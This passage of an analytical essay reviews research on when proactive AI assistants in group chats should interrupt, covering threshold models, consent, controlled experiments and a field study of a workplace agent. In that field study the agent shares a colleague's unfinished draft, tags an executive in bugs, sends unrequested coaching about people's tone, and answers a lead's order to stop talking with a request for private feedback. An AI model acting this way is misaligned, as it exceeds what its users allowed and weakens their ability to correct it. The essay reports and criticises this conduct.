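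The assistant doesn't expect waiting to make it more confident on average, since 91 per cent and 23 per cent, weighted by their chances, average 70 per cent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that waiting still has value because new evidence can improve the decision, much as a stock option has value even if nobody can predict which way the price will move. In Priya's case, waiting is better unless the delay destroys about two-thirds of the answer's value, as it might if the lorry is already in the street.

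In their framework for proactive service agents, Tang and colleagues count the chance to observe more and speak later as part of the value of silence. Their agent intervenes only if some permitted action is worth more than staying silent. The retail assistant in *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) similarly forecasts the results of holding back and of its other options.

Deployed products may be less careful. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, examined public information about five coding agents and found no clear evidence that any of them calculates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats silence as an explicit choice. In their example, a payment provider announces that it will retire an old interface in two weeks. The agent should say nothing while the only evidence is a release note and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident.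 It should speak up once the developer's current work touches the affected code and the team has agreed to migrate that week.

Even if each of ten tips passes the threshold, together they might teach people to ignore the assistant. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who always decides correctly in familiar situations but is right only 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. Redundant advice makes this user less attentive to later advice. The user made 91 per cent of decisions correctly with an assistant that planned for this, 85 per cent with one that always advised and 77 per cent with one that never did. But when the simulated user also made mistakes in 20 per cent of familiar situations, constant advice worked best. Steyvers and Mayer didn't test the model on real people, so it shows how restraint could help over time, but not how much it does.

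### PRISM's two estimates

Horvitz's p combines two things that can come apart. A flatmate who is late with the rent may need a reminder but be unwilling to accept one in front of everyone else. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate separately the probability that a person needs help and the probability that they would accept it if the assistant offered. Their gate, the part of the system that decides whether to speak, requires

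p_accept ≥ C_false / (C_false + p_need × C_miss).

With Priya's original costs of 1 and 3, the assistant's threshold for interrupting is a 25 per cent chance of acceptance if she certainly needs help, 40 per cent if there is a 50 per cent chance that she needs it, and 77 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance. When the estimated chance of acceptance is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, PRISM makes a second, slower pass with more reasoning.

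Fu and colleagues trained a small model, PRISM, on 1,800 examples labelled by a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and three language models voted on whether each intervention was right. About 23 per cent of PRISM's interventions were false alarms, compared with 28 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 52 per cent for GPT-4o. PRISM missed about 1 per cent of the occasions when help was called for. Human judges also found 26 to 30 per cent fewer false alarms from PRISM than from DeepSeek-R1.

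Slow reasoning worked best when used selectively. In a separate comparison, using it on the closest 11 per cent or so of cases cut false alarms from 29 to 21 per cent, while using it on every case cut them only to 25 per cent and took much longer. Need also mattered a great deal. When the gate considered acceptance alone, 62.5 per cent of its interventions were false alarms. Fu and colleagues attribute this to users often accepting help that comes at the wrong time. If so, an assistant that learns only from accepted offers will overestimate how welcome it is.

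The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. An adaptive threshold helps only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events rated 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than the adaptive one on an untrained model's uncalibrated estimates. According to an appendix, the reported results also use a different formula for the gate, C_miss × p_need / (C_false + C_miss × p_need). This threshold rises as need increases, whereas the derivation requires it to fall. The experiments therefore support making two estimates and thinking longer about close calls, but they don't show that the derived threshold is right.

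PRISM also assumes one user and fixed penalties for errors, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a miss becomes more serious as a deadline approaches. In a group, the gate would also need a rule for whose acceptance counts, since Priya may welcome a reply that the others resent.

### Cost or condition

All these calculations put intrusion on the same scale as the benefits of help, so a large enough benefit can always justify it. Tang and colleagues reject this for actions that nobody has authorised. Their agent first discards any action that its record of consent doesn't cover or whose chance of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, however large its expected benefit. The record always permits silence, and the agent may still be able to ask for permission. For the remaining actions, it weighs interruption and loss of privacy against the benefits.

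The argument for judging an interruption only by whether its benefit outweighs the intrusion starts from everyday cases. A flatmate who knocks on a closed door to return a lost phone has no permission to interrupt, but hardly anyone would object. People seldom list in advance everything they would welcome, so an assistant that needs explicit permission will withhold some help that everyone would have liked. Asking for permission also interrupts people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that asking for consent to every decision would probably fail for the same reason as cookie banners, which people have learned to click through without thinking.

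Standing permissions also have problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a professional software background supervised agents doing everyday tasks. The design in which they wrote reusable rules in advance let through more actions outside the assigned task than either of the other two designs. The designs differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the cause. People may also struggle to correct a bad rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke a permission they had already given. A defender of weighing objections against benefits can add that strong objections don't need a separate category, because a designer can give them a very large weight.

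The best reply is that the assistant itself estimates how much good a message will do. Suppose a designer subtracts 100 units from the assistant's score for posting without permission. The assistant will then post whenever it estimates the benefit at more than 100 units. If it considers many possible messages, it will tend to pick the ones whose benefits it has overestimated. As Tang and colleagues note, it also sees how people react when it intervenes, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether they needed help. A more capable assistant would make fewer errors, but it would also find more reasons to speak.

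Even a correct guess that people will be pleased doesn't give an assistant permission, which "still requires a separate basis", according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026). Adding up benefits and harms across a group makes the problem worse. If a message about Ben's hospital appointment pleases his four friends by 1 unit each and harms him by 3, posting it has a net benefit of 1, although Ben has the most at stake and gets nothing in return.

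These arguments are stronger for some actions than for others. If the flatmates have let the assistant into their chat to answer questions, a needless answer about glass collection wastes a few seconds, and it makes sense to weigh that against the likely benefit of answering. Sending Ben's news to his manager is hard to undo and affects his life outside the chat, so it should require his permission however useful the assistant expects it to be. Tang and colleagues similarly separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments.

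*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent normally holds little authority but can request more, temporarily, within limits set by its owner. Each extension is harder to get as the agent's power grows, and some combinations of authority are forbidden entirely. This limits how often an agent uses its wider powers, but it still depends on the owner to decide which combinations to forbid.

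### Emergencies

Emergencies are the hardest cases for the permission view. Suppose one of Priya's flatmates writes late one night that the kitchen smells of gas and he is going to bed. The flatmates have let the assistant read the chat and keep a shopping list, but not post. If a missed warning would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is 6/1,006, or about 0.6 per cent, so the assistant should warn them even if a leak is unlikely. A strict permission rule would keep it silent, which hardly anyone would defend.

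Tang and colleagues handle this by removing the assistant's discretion over some alarms. If a protocol requires an alarm, the system must raise it without applying the usual gate. Supporters of the cost view can fairly object that nobody can list every emergency in advance, and that whoever writes the protocol is still weighing interruption against silence. But the protocol's writers can do this calmly and openly beforehand, and the flatmates can inspect the result. The writers can also cover unforeseen dangers with a broad permission, such as "warn us if somebody may be in serious danger".

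Emergencies are a problem for the cost view too. An assistant that warns people at a 1 per cent risk will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the flatmates may start ignoring it. If preventing a death is worth enough, the same arithmetic could also justify reading every private message in the building in case one mentions gas. Fu and colleagues themselves call for hard safety constraints, so that a gate based on costs can't suppress critical security warnings. Emergencies are therefore a good reason to agree on exceptions early rather than let the assistant decide for itself when permission no longer matters.

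In a flat shared by six people, someone still has to decide whose permission counts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate group consent, and leaves open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders. If any one flatmate can authorise the assistant, the other five have no protection, but if all six must agree, one person can deprive the rest of its help. It seems reasonable to let each person veto the passing on of their own messages, since the others lose little by it. All six would probably agree to gas warnings. A flatmate who wants no other posts from the assistant is harder to accommodate, because she would also see any answers it gave the others in the chat.

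## Controlled experiments on uninvited help

To use Horvitz's threshold, a designer needs to know how much harm an unwanted message does and how much good a welcome one does. Observing ordinary use of a product gives poor estimates of both. People who switch on a proactive feature probably already like such features, and an assistant may speak up mostly when somebody is having trouble, so its messages can seem to cause problems that were already there. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose at random who gets uninvited help. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the help or something else the researchers changed along with it.

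### Getting more done and liking it less

The most encouraging early result came from programming. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant into a web-based code editor and compared several proactive versions with a chat assistant that only answered questions. The proactive versions read the programmer's code and earlier questions, then suggested things such as a bug fix or a new feature, timing each suggestion by what the programmer had just been doing. Suggestions appeared in the chat panel as single sentences, which the programmer could expand or ignore. People completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks with proactive assistance.

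More frequent suggestions still improved productivity, but they halved participants' preference for the proactive assistant over the ordinary one. A company that measured only completed tasks could therefore choose a version its users like much less. Language models have improved so much since then that the 12 to 18 per cent figure is mainly of historical interest. The gap between productivity and preference may well remain, because even excellent suggestions can come too often.

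The setting also favoured the assistant. Each programmer worked alone on tasks the researchers had set, could usually run the code to see whether a suggestion worked, and could ignore the suggestion without anyone noticing. In a group chat, everyone sees the suggestion, including the person whose work it implicitly corrects.

### Self-threat

People might dislike useful help partly because it makes them feel less capable. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested this idea with two experiments on *self-threat*, which people feel when an event challenges their sense of themselves as good or successful. At work, that sense depends largely on doing the job well and independently. An unrequested offer of help can imply that somebody has noticed you struggling. Harari and Amir call unrequested help *anticipatory* and requested help *reactive*.

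In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or Taylor, a colleague who wrote to them on Microsoft Teams. Some participants read that they had asked for ideas, and others read that a message had popped up offering ideas. All participants then rated how much they agreed, for example, that the helper made them question their competence.

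| Helper | Who started it | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept the help (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | The participant asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Taylor | Taylor offered | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | The participant asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT offered | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from Taylor and about a quarter of a standard deviation when it came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was more threatening than the colleague when people had asked for help, but not when the help was uninvited. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague feels acceptable because colleagues return favours, and that this doesn't apply to software. But they didn't measure reciprocity. One of the five self-threat statements was about losing status for having used the helper's ideas, so people may simply worry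 about how it looks to use AI.

All four threat scores are well below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't feel very threatened. The scores varied more when participants hadn't asked for the help, which suggests that some people minded it a lot while many hardly minded it. A group of six would probably include both kinds of people.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, used an imaginary PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI to test whether asking permission helps. Average self-threat was 2.47 when participants had asked for help, 2.93 when PPointAI offered help and asked whether to proceed, and 2.84 when it had already drafted a presentation without asking. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so asking permission didn't detectably reduce the threat. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the offer required people to upload their data in return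 for a promise of ideas, whereas the uninvited draft was already finished.

Harari and Amir conclude that self-threat makes people less willing to accept help. Each extra point of threat went with 0.42 points less willingness in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second. If these rates apply equally to every condition, threat accounts for about a quarter of the fall in willingness when ChatGPT offered help and roughly half when PPointAI did. Other things must therefore matter too, and Harari and Amir accept that losing control over how the work proceeds may be one of them. Even the part that threat seems to explain is uncertain, because they randomly varied the help but not the threat. Someone who found the message irritating might have reported both more threat and less willingness.

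### Competence in front of colleagues

The people in these scenarios were working at their own screens, but when an assistant interrupts a meeting, colleagues also see who needed help and who supplied the answer. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, filmed four versions of a meeting between a team lead, three team members and TAI, an assistant in the form of a talking pot on the table in front of the lead. TAI either spoke only when somebody addressed it by name or interrupted often, and its advice was either good or poor. In one scene, the lead asked about holiday plans. The competent, proactive TAI suggested everybody mark their dates on a digital calendar, where overlaps would be visible. The incompetent, reactive TAI waited for a question and then suggested everybody email the lead.

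Fifty people watched all four videos. Half had leadership jobs and answered as if they were the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and judged the lead as team members would. The table gives the answers from the lead's point of view.

| Rating of the lead | Poor advice, when asked | Poor advice, uninvited | Good advice, when asked | Good advice, uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 3.87 | 5.79 | 4.21 |
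| Accountability (1 to 7) | 5.41 | 5.45 | 5.72 | 4.53 |
| Motivating potential of the job (up to 125) | 46 | 44 | 50 | 22 |

The lead was best off with a competent assistant that waited to be asked. When that assistant gave advice unasked, confidence and accountability each fell by more than a point, and the motivation score fell by more than half. Uninvited bad advice did much less harm, perhaps because the lead still had to do the thinking. The motivation score somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it multiplies the ratings for autonomy and feedback instead of averaging them. When the competent assistant's advice was uninvited, autonomy fell from 3.7 to 2.4 on a five-point scale and feedback from 3.8 to 2.6, enough together to halve the score. Team members' ratings of the lead showed much the same pattern.

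In calculations about when to interrupt, an assistant with better answers should usually speak more often. Better answers make an interruption more useful to the task, but they may also leave the person in charge with less that feels like their own work. A designer who counts only the irritation and lost time caused by false alarms will miss this loss, because it can happen even when the advice is right.

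Ghosh and colleagues also measured territoriality, defined in their questionnaire as reluctance to share information or resources. Viewers' ratings of the lead's territoriality fell from 5.48 to 2.19 when the competent TAI became proactive, though an intrusive assistant might be expected to make people more territorial. The questionnaire treats territoriality as one part of feeling that work belongs to you, so the fall may mean that viewers no longer thought the lead had much to defend. It may also just reflect that the lead shared the meeting with a device that kept talking. Ratings of a filmed meeting can't show whether a real team lead would yield to the assistant or unplug it.

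The design probably made the differences larger, because every viewer saw all four videos, which made the contrast obvious, and because the proactive TAI spoke more often as well as without invitation. Viewers also found it harder to imagine themselves in the proactive scenes than in the matching reactive ones. The study is therefore better evidence that competence and initiative interact than of how much an ordinary interruption would demoralise someone.

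### Asking before intervening

If uninvited advice can undermine people, an assistant might do better to find out first what they want. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* for video meetings in which a few people do most of the talking. They asked nine people to design a "virtual co-host" that would make such meetings fairer, and all nine wanted to keep some control over what it did. One participant proposed that the software should detect a possible problem, message the people affected to check whether it was right, and only then prompt somebody to act. Houtti and colleagues adopted this sequence and named it "Observe, Ask, Intervene".

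Somebody who has been silent for ten minutes may be shut out of the discussion, or she may have nothing to add. A fully autonomous co-host would have to guess which, and might embarrass her by inviting her to speak in front of everybody. Under the framework, the co-host asks her privately whether she would like to speak, and prompts the current speaker to make room only if she says yes. The designers wanted criticism to be private too. One predicted that a public display of speaking time would make talkative people anxious and leave them counting the seconds.

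The researchers then built a simple rule-based co-host and tested it in a laboratory, where 68 people in 12 groups of four to seven did a structured task by video call. Seven of the groups had the co-host. In interviews afterwards, 18 people who had used it said that its questions gave them control and barely distracted them, and that they preferred being asked to having an assistant that acted by itself. Groups with the co-host also rated their meetings more highly. But the meeting hosts and the people who talked too much found reasons to dismiss its criticism. Houtti and colleagues conclude that software exerts little social pressure, which makes awkward feedback easier both to give and to ignore.

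The study compared groups with a co-host to groups without one, so the better ratings don't show how much asking first contributed. The evidence for asking comes from the interviews. It is useful because the interviewees had experienced the questions in a live meeting, but it concerns what they liked, not how well the meetings went.

This preference seems to conflict with the PPointAI result, in which people felt just as threatened when the assistant asked permission first. The reason may be that the two assistants asked different sorts of question. PPointAI asked whether it could help the user with her own presentation, which implied that she needed help. The co-host asked for something only the participant knew, such as whether she wanted to speak, and its purpose was to improve the meeting rather than to do her work for her. A question can give people control over what happens next without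 undoing what the interruption implied about them. If this explanation is right, people should welcome "Would you like to come in here?" more than "You seem to be struggling, may I help?", but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Hints and summaries in the escape room

An escape-room experiment tested more directly how uninvited help affects a group at work. For *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 people at the Honda Research Institute in California, who already knew one another, and put them in six groups of four. Each group attempted three digital puzzles spread across two screens, with 20 minutes for each puzzle. They did one without AI, one with a "peer" agent called Ava and one with a "facilitator" called Fiona. The researchers varied the order and which agent went with which puzzle, so that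 neither agent got the easy puzzle more often.

Every three minutes, Ava announced "I have a thought!" and read out an idea about the puzzle that the researchers had generated in advance. About half of these ideas linked the right parts of the two screens, and none contained the solution. Participants could also type questions to Ava. Fiona suggested ways to divide the work, reminded the group of the time and posted short summaries of what people had said, but offered no ideas about the puzzle.

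The groups did best with Fiona and worst with Ava. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adjusted the scores for puzzle difficulty and ranked all 18 sessions, with higher ranks for better performance. The average rank was 14.5 with Fiona, 9.3 without AI and 4.7 with Ava. The difference between the two agents was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Neither agent differed significantly from no AI, although both comparisons came close (p = 0.07). Six groups are too few to establish whether Ava was worse than no AI, which is the most important comparison for deciding when an assistant should stay out.

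People also found the work more demanding with Ava than with Fiona or without AI, by more than 0.8 standard deviations in both comparisons on a standard workload questionnaire. Fourteen of the 24 said its contributions disrupted their collaboration. Seven said using Ava made them less involved with their group, and one trusted it so completely that he assumed the group was too "dumb to understand" its answers. Nine valued its hints, mostly because they arrived when the group was stuck, and one group credited Ava with most of its progress.

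Ava spoke at fixed intervals, so a hint reached a stuck group only by luck. Better timing would presumably have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Fiona also followed a schedule. The agents' roles seem to matter more. Twenty participants said they had forgotten or ignored Fiona, and people lose little by ignoring a summary of their own conversation. Somebody has to stop and check a new idea about the puzzle, though, because it might be the answer. About half the time, Ava's ideas connected the wrong things. Some of the extra work also came from typing questions to Ava and reading long replies, which was help people had requested. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of the interruptions.

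Role and timing together also help explain why uninvited suggestions worked for the programmers in *Need Help?*. Each programmer saw a one-sentence summary, timed using their recent activity, and nobody else had to deal with it, whereas Ava's ideas interrupted four people at once.

Participants misjudged which agent had helped them. They rated Ava far higher than Fiona for improving their coordination, and nobody in the interviews credited Fiona's features for the better scores. People credit help they notice, but they soon forget a reminder to split up the work. An assistant that learned from the groups' ratings would therefore have become more like Ava.

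Experience may also change how people react to uninvited help. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared a proactive robot with a reactive one in group escape rooms. Among the 39 people who had never been in an escape room, those with the proactive robot solved the fourth puzzle in 36 per cent less time and rated the robot about 0.7 standard deviations more competent. The 17 people with experience found the reactive robot more likeable, by about 1.2 standard deviations. A likely reason is that hints help beginners who are stuck but spoil the puzzle for people who want to solve it themselves. However, 17 people is a small sample, and inexperience alone can't make hints useful, because most of the Honda participants had rarely or never played such games either.

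### Five weeks with the same agent

All the experiments so far recorded first impressions, and people who use an assistant for longer might get used to it or tire of it. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates who worked with the same AI teammate, Alex Ivy, in weekly chats of about ten minutes. It joined in when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent. Nine teams had a version that challenged their ideas. Eight had a supportive version, which drew in quieter members and pointed out overlooked contributions but could not propose solutions. The analysis covers 48 students and four sessions. It excludes one session because of a technical fault and another because its task instructions were much longer.

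Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session, by about 1.6 standard deviations overall. Yet teams with the supportive agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, and higher by the end. Students' use of positive words in recorded spoken reflections showed a similar reversal, so the first session alone would have made the supportive agent look worse on both measures.

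The agent may not have caused this improvement. Its designers hoped that drawing in quiet members would change a team's habits, which could take weeks. But some students called it an "annoying cheerleader", and teams that found it less helpful tended to report more improvement in their collaboration (r = 0.64). Nixon and colleagues accept that these teams may have bonded over their shared annoyance with the agent. They also found and tested this pattern in the same data, and they measured collaboration with only three questions. Every team had an agent, so the study compares two ways of intervening and can't show that either was better than leaving the students alone.

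Helpfulness ratings rose and fell with how much the agent wrote in a session. Students' trust in AI before the course made no detectable difference. In *Need Help?*, by contrast, more frequent suggestions made the assistant less popular, but the programmers there were choosing between assistants, one of which would leave them alone. The students were rating how much an agent had contributed to an assigned discussion, and one that had to withhold ideas could easily seem useless. The platform also limited the agent to roughly 30 per cent of the messages, slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and one agent. These students never experienced a really quiet teammate, so their ratings are weak evidence that people want assistants to talk more, although a developer who maximised such ratings would still end up with a talkative one.

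### Nobody's own space

Differences in role explain much of the disagreement among these experiments, and differences in timing explain some. The effect of consent is unknown because none of the experiments varied who had agreed to the assistant's presence. Everyone who took part in person had volunteered for a study or enrolled in a course that used the agent. None of them met an assistant that another member of the group had added without asking. The experiments on asking first tested permission for a single intervention, a much smaller matter than permission to be present.

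The participants also had little of their own to protect from the assistant. Some knew each other, since the Honda groups were colleagues and the student teams stayed together for weeks. But the puzzles belonged to the researchers and were over in 20 minutes, and the client presentation and the meeting with the talking pot were imaginary. Nobody had spent years writing in the space the assistant entered, or had confided in the other people there believing that nobody else was listening.

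This could bias the results in either direction. During a countdown, every interruption takes time that players need, so Ava was probably more disruptive in an escape room than it would be in a chat that people read when they have time. The experiments probably underestimate the harm in spaces that belong to the people using them. Measures of task performance and workload would not have captured the harm done when recipe-card tips cut short Nina's conversation with her brother.

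Researchers could test consent and territory more directly with groups that already share a chat. Randomly imposing an assistant on these groups would override the consent under study, but researchers could offer one and randomly assign whether any one member can accept it or everyone must agree. The most informative measure might be what people stop writing once the assistant is added, which none of these experiments recorded.

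## A field study of a proactive agent in workplace teams

Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google studied how people react when a proactive agent joins chats and documents they already share, which the experiments had not covered. Their agent, Team Agent, ran for five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company, and the deployment produced over 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the others were research scientists, programme managers and a product manager.

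The researchers deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the interviews can show how an agent helps or causes trouble, but not how often. Eight of the 17 participants had used it for a month or less, and all worked at a company where people are keen to experiment with new AI. Some of the researchers had developed the agent. The three who did the interviews told participants that they had not helped build it and that its developers would not see raw data with names attached. Participants seem to have spoken frankly, since many of their comments are scathing.

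Team Agent could post in a group chat, react with emoji, create and comment on documents, tag people in bug reports and message individuals privately without being asked. Its developers aimed for as much autonomy and initiative as possible and gave it a friendly manner. A quieter agent might not cause some of the trouble that Team Agent did.

The agent also had several safeguards. Teams signed an opt-in to join. The agent could send direct messages only to people on an allow list that each team defined. People could use a #NoAgent tag to mark what it should leave alone, and its developers had hard-coded a separation between one-to-one conversations and the information available to it in the group.

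### The poster and the design document

One participant kept a draft poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the draft. The participant was dismayed because the poster wasn't ready and nobody else was supposed to see it yet.

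The agent had broken no access rule, since anyone on the team could have opened the folder. But colleagues who share a folder often leave one another's drafts alone until the author invites them to look. In the chat, "I can't wait to show you" meant that the draft would be shared a little later, but the agent responded as if it were a request for the file.

Another participant was delighted when the agent did almost the same thing. A technical lead asked it for a good design document, and it found one that the participant had posted in the chat a month earlier, where it had got lost among other messages. The lead approved the design. In this case, the author had already chosen to show the document to the group. A simple rule would separate the two cases without requiring the agent to judge whether a draft is ready. The agent could link to anything the author had posted in that chat, but would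 have to ask the author before linking to a file that was only stored where the team could reach it.

The agent found the design document after the lead asked it a question, so a purely reactive assistant could have found the same file. This makes the example weaker evidence for proactive help.

### Comments, tags and an obscure bug

The agent also treated every file in a shared repository as equally current, so it cited old or speculative notes as if the team had agreed on them. When two versions of a document differed, it flagged the difference as an error. One participant said developers arrived one morning to a batch of notifications about these comments, which took them away from their planned work. After informal brainstorming in another chat, the agent created documents that nobody wanted or opened. It also tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because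 it didn't distinguish executives on the team's list from the people who fix bugs.

The agent's persistence could also be valuable. A participant who complained that it "polluted" documents also credited it with finding a bug in a way that probably no human would have tried. If the agent had checked only where people expected problems, it would have annoyed them less but probably missed that bug.

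A team might keep most of this benefit by having the agent check everything and send one list to one person, who could decide which items deserved a colleague's attention. That person would have extra work and might overlook the one important item among twenty false errors, but the other developers could work through the morning with fewer interruptions.

Errors also lasted longer because the software gave people no easy way to isolate and reverse a series of edits the agent had made to a shared document. Qadri and colleagues recommend giving agents their own permissions, marking their actions clearly and letting people roll back everything an agent did in one step. These changes would make mistakes in documents easier to correct, but they would not have helped the owner of the poster, whose colleagues had already seen the link.

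### When to suggest a meeting

When two people were monopolising the conversation in a channel with 1,500 members, Team Agent encouraged them to continue in a side thread. One participant thought it had handled this very well. Another was pleased when it suggested turning a long group chat exchange into a meeting.

In other discussions, similar suggestions were unhelpful. One participant described lively discussions in which people were just adding points of view. The agent summarised two positions as if settling a dispute and asked whether the people holding them would like to meet, but they were happy to continue where they were. Another participant pointed out that such an offer creates a social obligation, because two colleagues have to turn down a meeting with each other that neither of them proposed.

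Qadri and colleagues explain these failures by what the agent could detect. It could count messages and measure how quickly people replied, but it couldn't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one. In the huge channel, the count was nearly all it needed, because moving an exchange to a side thread barely inconveniences two people and spares almost 1,500 others, whether the exchange is friendly or hostile. In a small team's chat, most of the readers may be taking part, and thirty quick messages could mean a quarrel or an excellent discussion. An agent can judge a channel's size much more reliably than its mood, so it would be sensible to let it manage traffic in large channels and keep it from mediating in small ones.

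### An emoji that looked like an answer

People at work use reactions to show that they have seen a request or dealt with it. A reaction from an agent can therefore mislead them, even though it seems the least intrusive thing an agent can do in a chat, because nobody has to read or answer it. One participant described asking for help in a group thread and getting a response from the agent. Colleagues then said nothing because they assumed somebody was handling the problem, but the agent did nothing useful. The participant called this a "bystander effect".

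In Horvitz's calculation, false alarms and misses are alternatives, but here the agent's intervention caused a miss by stopping other people from helping. Only the person still waiting for help knew that something had gone wrong, since the agent and the colleagues would have had no reason to notice.

The problem is fairly easy to fix. An agent could avoid any reaction that the team uses to mean "seen" or "done" unless it has taken on the task, and then state in words what it is going to do. A second participant complained that the agent's reactions "muddle the waters" of a conversation, which suggests that many teams would lose little if it stopped using reactions altogether.

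### Private messages about tone

Team Agent's developers also gave it a coaching function, intended to encourage healthy communication. When somebody made a sarcastic joke in one team's chat, the agent took it seriously and sent a private message objecting to the joke's language and mood. This "freaked" out one team member. Another participant came to feel they had to be extremely positive all the time, or the agent would complain to them.

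Team Agent kept its criticism private, as the designers in Houtti and colleagues' study had wanted, but its messages also showed that it had been assessing how people spoke to one another. People in those meetings knew what the co-host was for, but a team that adds an agent to track its projects has less reason to expect it to comment on members' jokes.

The separation between private and group conversations didn't prevent these messages. It stopped the agent from sharing with the group what someone had told it privately, but evidently let it message people privately about what they had said in the group.

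In one team-wide channel, an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking. It sent the lead a private message, thanking them for the direct feedback and asking them to give such feedback privately in future. The lead was impressed and showed everyone a screenshot. A participant who saw it concluded that the agent had feelings and thought the message encouraged better behaviour.

The reply was polite, but worrying given how simple the instruction was. Somebody with authority over the channel wanted the agent to be quiet, and it answered with a request about how to address it. When a member of another team told the agent to respond less, it would agree, but they couldn't tell whether it had stored the instruction, or find where. People need a way to silence an agent that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets what they say, such as a setting that everyone in the channel can see.

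Some participants wanted more criticism from the agent. One argued that a good programme manager tells people when they are talking nonsense, and didn't want the agent to always be deferential. Another hoped it would prod colleagues who had left tasks unfinished. A third was glad that it had messaged them directly when their work drifted from the team's plan. A manager could imagine welcoming a private message from a good enough agent if they had behaved badly in the chat, because nobody else might dare to raise the subject.

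Others thought personal feedback should come only from people. One regarded it as a manager's job, and another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would have strongly disliked getting it from an agent. Part of this disagreement is about what the agent comments on. Most of the corrections that participants praised were about work, which could be compared with the team's plan. They were upset by coaching about tone, for which the agent had no agreed standard.

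Rank may also matter, since a junior employee who receives criticism from software may wonder who else can read it, while a manager risks little. One participant suggested a code of conduct for agents, with some rules for the whole company and others for each team. A team could then allow its agent to chase overdue tasks but not to comment on anyone's manner.

### Leaving the channel

A *chilling effect* occurs when people say less because they think somebody is watching. Several participants said the agent made them feel watched. One compared it to Big Brother and suspected that their team had been using its chat less since the agent was added. Another had worked for a long time to make a team's chat a place for candid conversation, and felt that the agent undermined this. Some people set up private chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to have a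 space of their own.

Four of the 17 participants gave specific accounts of this, and the claim that a team was posting less is one member's guess. Qadri and colleagues did not measure changes in how much or how openly people wrote, though they point out that future studies could use chat logs to do so. Comparing the number of human messages before and after the agent joined would be a useful start, but it would miss people who kept posting and became more careful about what they wrote.

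Other evidence makes it plausible that a proactive agent can change what people say to one another. In randomised experiments reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people became more likely to discuss whatever part of the task an AI voice assistant had just mentioned. They also picked up some of its language, especially when it was helpful and sounded human. But those teams were following the assistant's lead, which is quite different from falling silent or leaving.

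According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent collected and stored data in functionally the same way as the email and chat systems that employees already used. But when software starts to interpret stored messages and act on them, the people who wrote them have a new reason to be careful, even if the company holds the same files. An archive keeps a sarcastic joke but doesn't send its author a message about it. It therefore seems premature to conclude that people were reacting to the agent's personality and had lost no privacy.

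Some teams connected one instance of the agent, with a single shared memory, to several channels, including a private one for team leads and others open to many teams. Participants feared that the agent would reveal to 1,500 people something it had learned among 20. They reported no actual leak of this kind, but one participant moved conversations about hiring out of the agent's view. This participant wanted the agent to follow the leads' discussions but didn't trust it to use discretion about what to repeat elsewhere.

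If people leave a channel quietly, the agent's owners may take the drop in arguments and complaints as a sign that the team has accepted the agent. Meanwhile, the agent loses access to discussions that would give it useful context about the team. Qadri and colleagues suggest that teams could agree on separate spaces where agents don't take part. These would at least include everyone, whereas a private chat set up to escape the agent may also leave out colleagues.

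### Separation that made the agent less useful

Some participants had the opposite complaint, that the agent kept information too strictly apart. Because of the hard-coded separation, it couldn't help the group using anything a person had told it privately. One participant compared this unfavourably with a human programme manager. People often tell a programme manager things they don't want in the group chat, and the manager doesn't repeat them but runs the project better for knowing them.

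Suppose an engineer tells the agent privately that she may soon change teams. A good manager would quietly avoid giving her a six-month task. With the separation in place, the agent will keep proposing her for it. Without the separation, the agent might reveal her news by proposing somebody else, because her colleagues could guess why.

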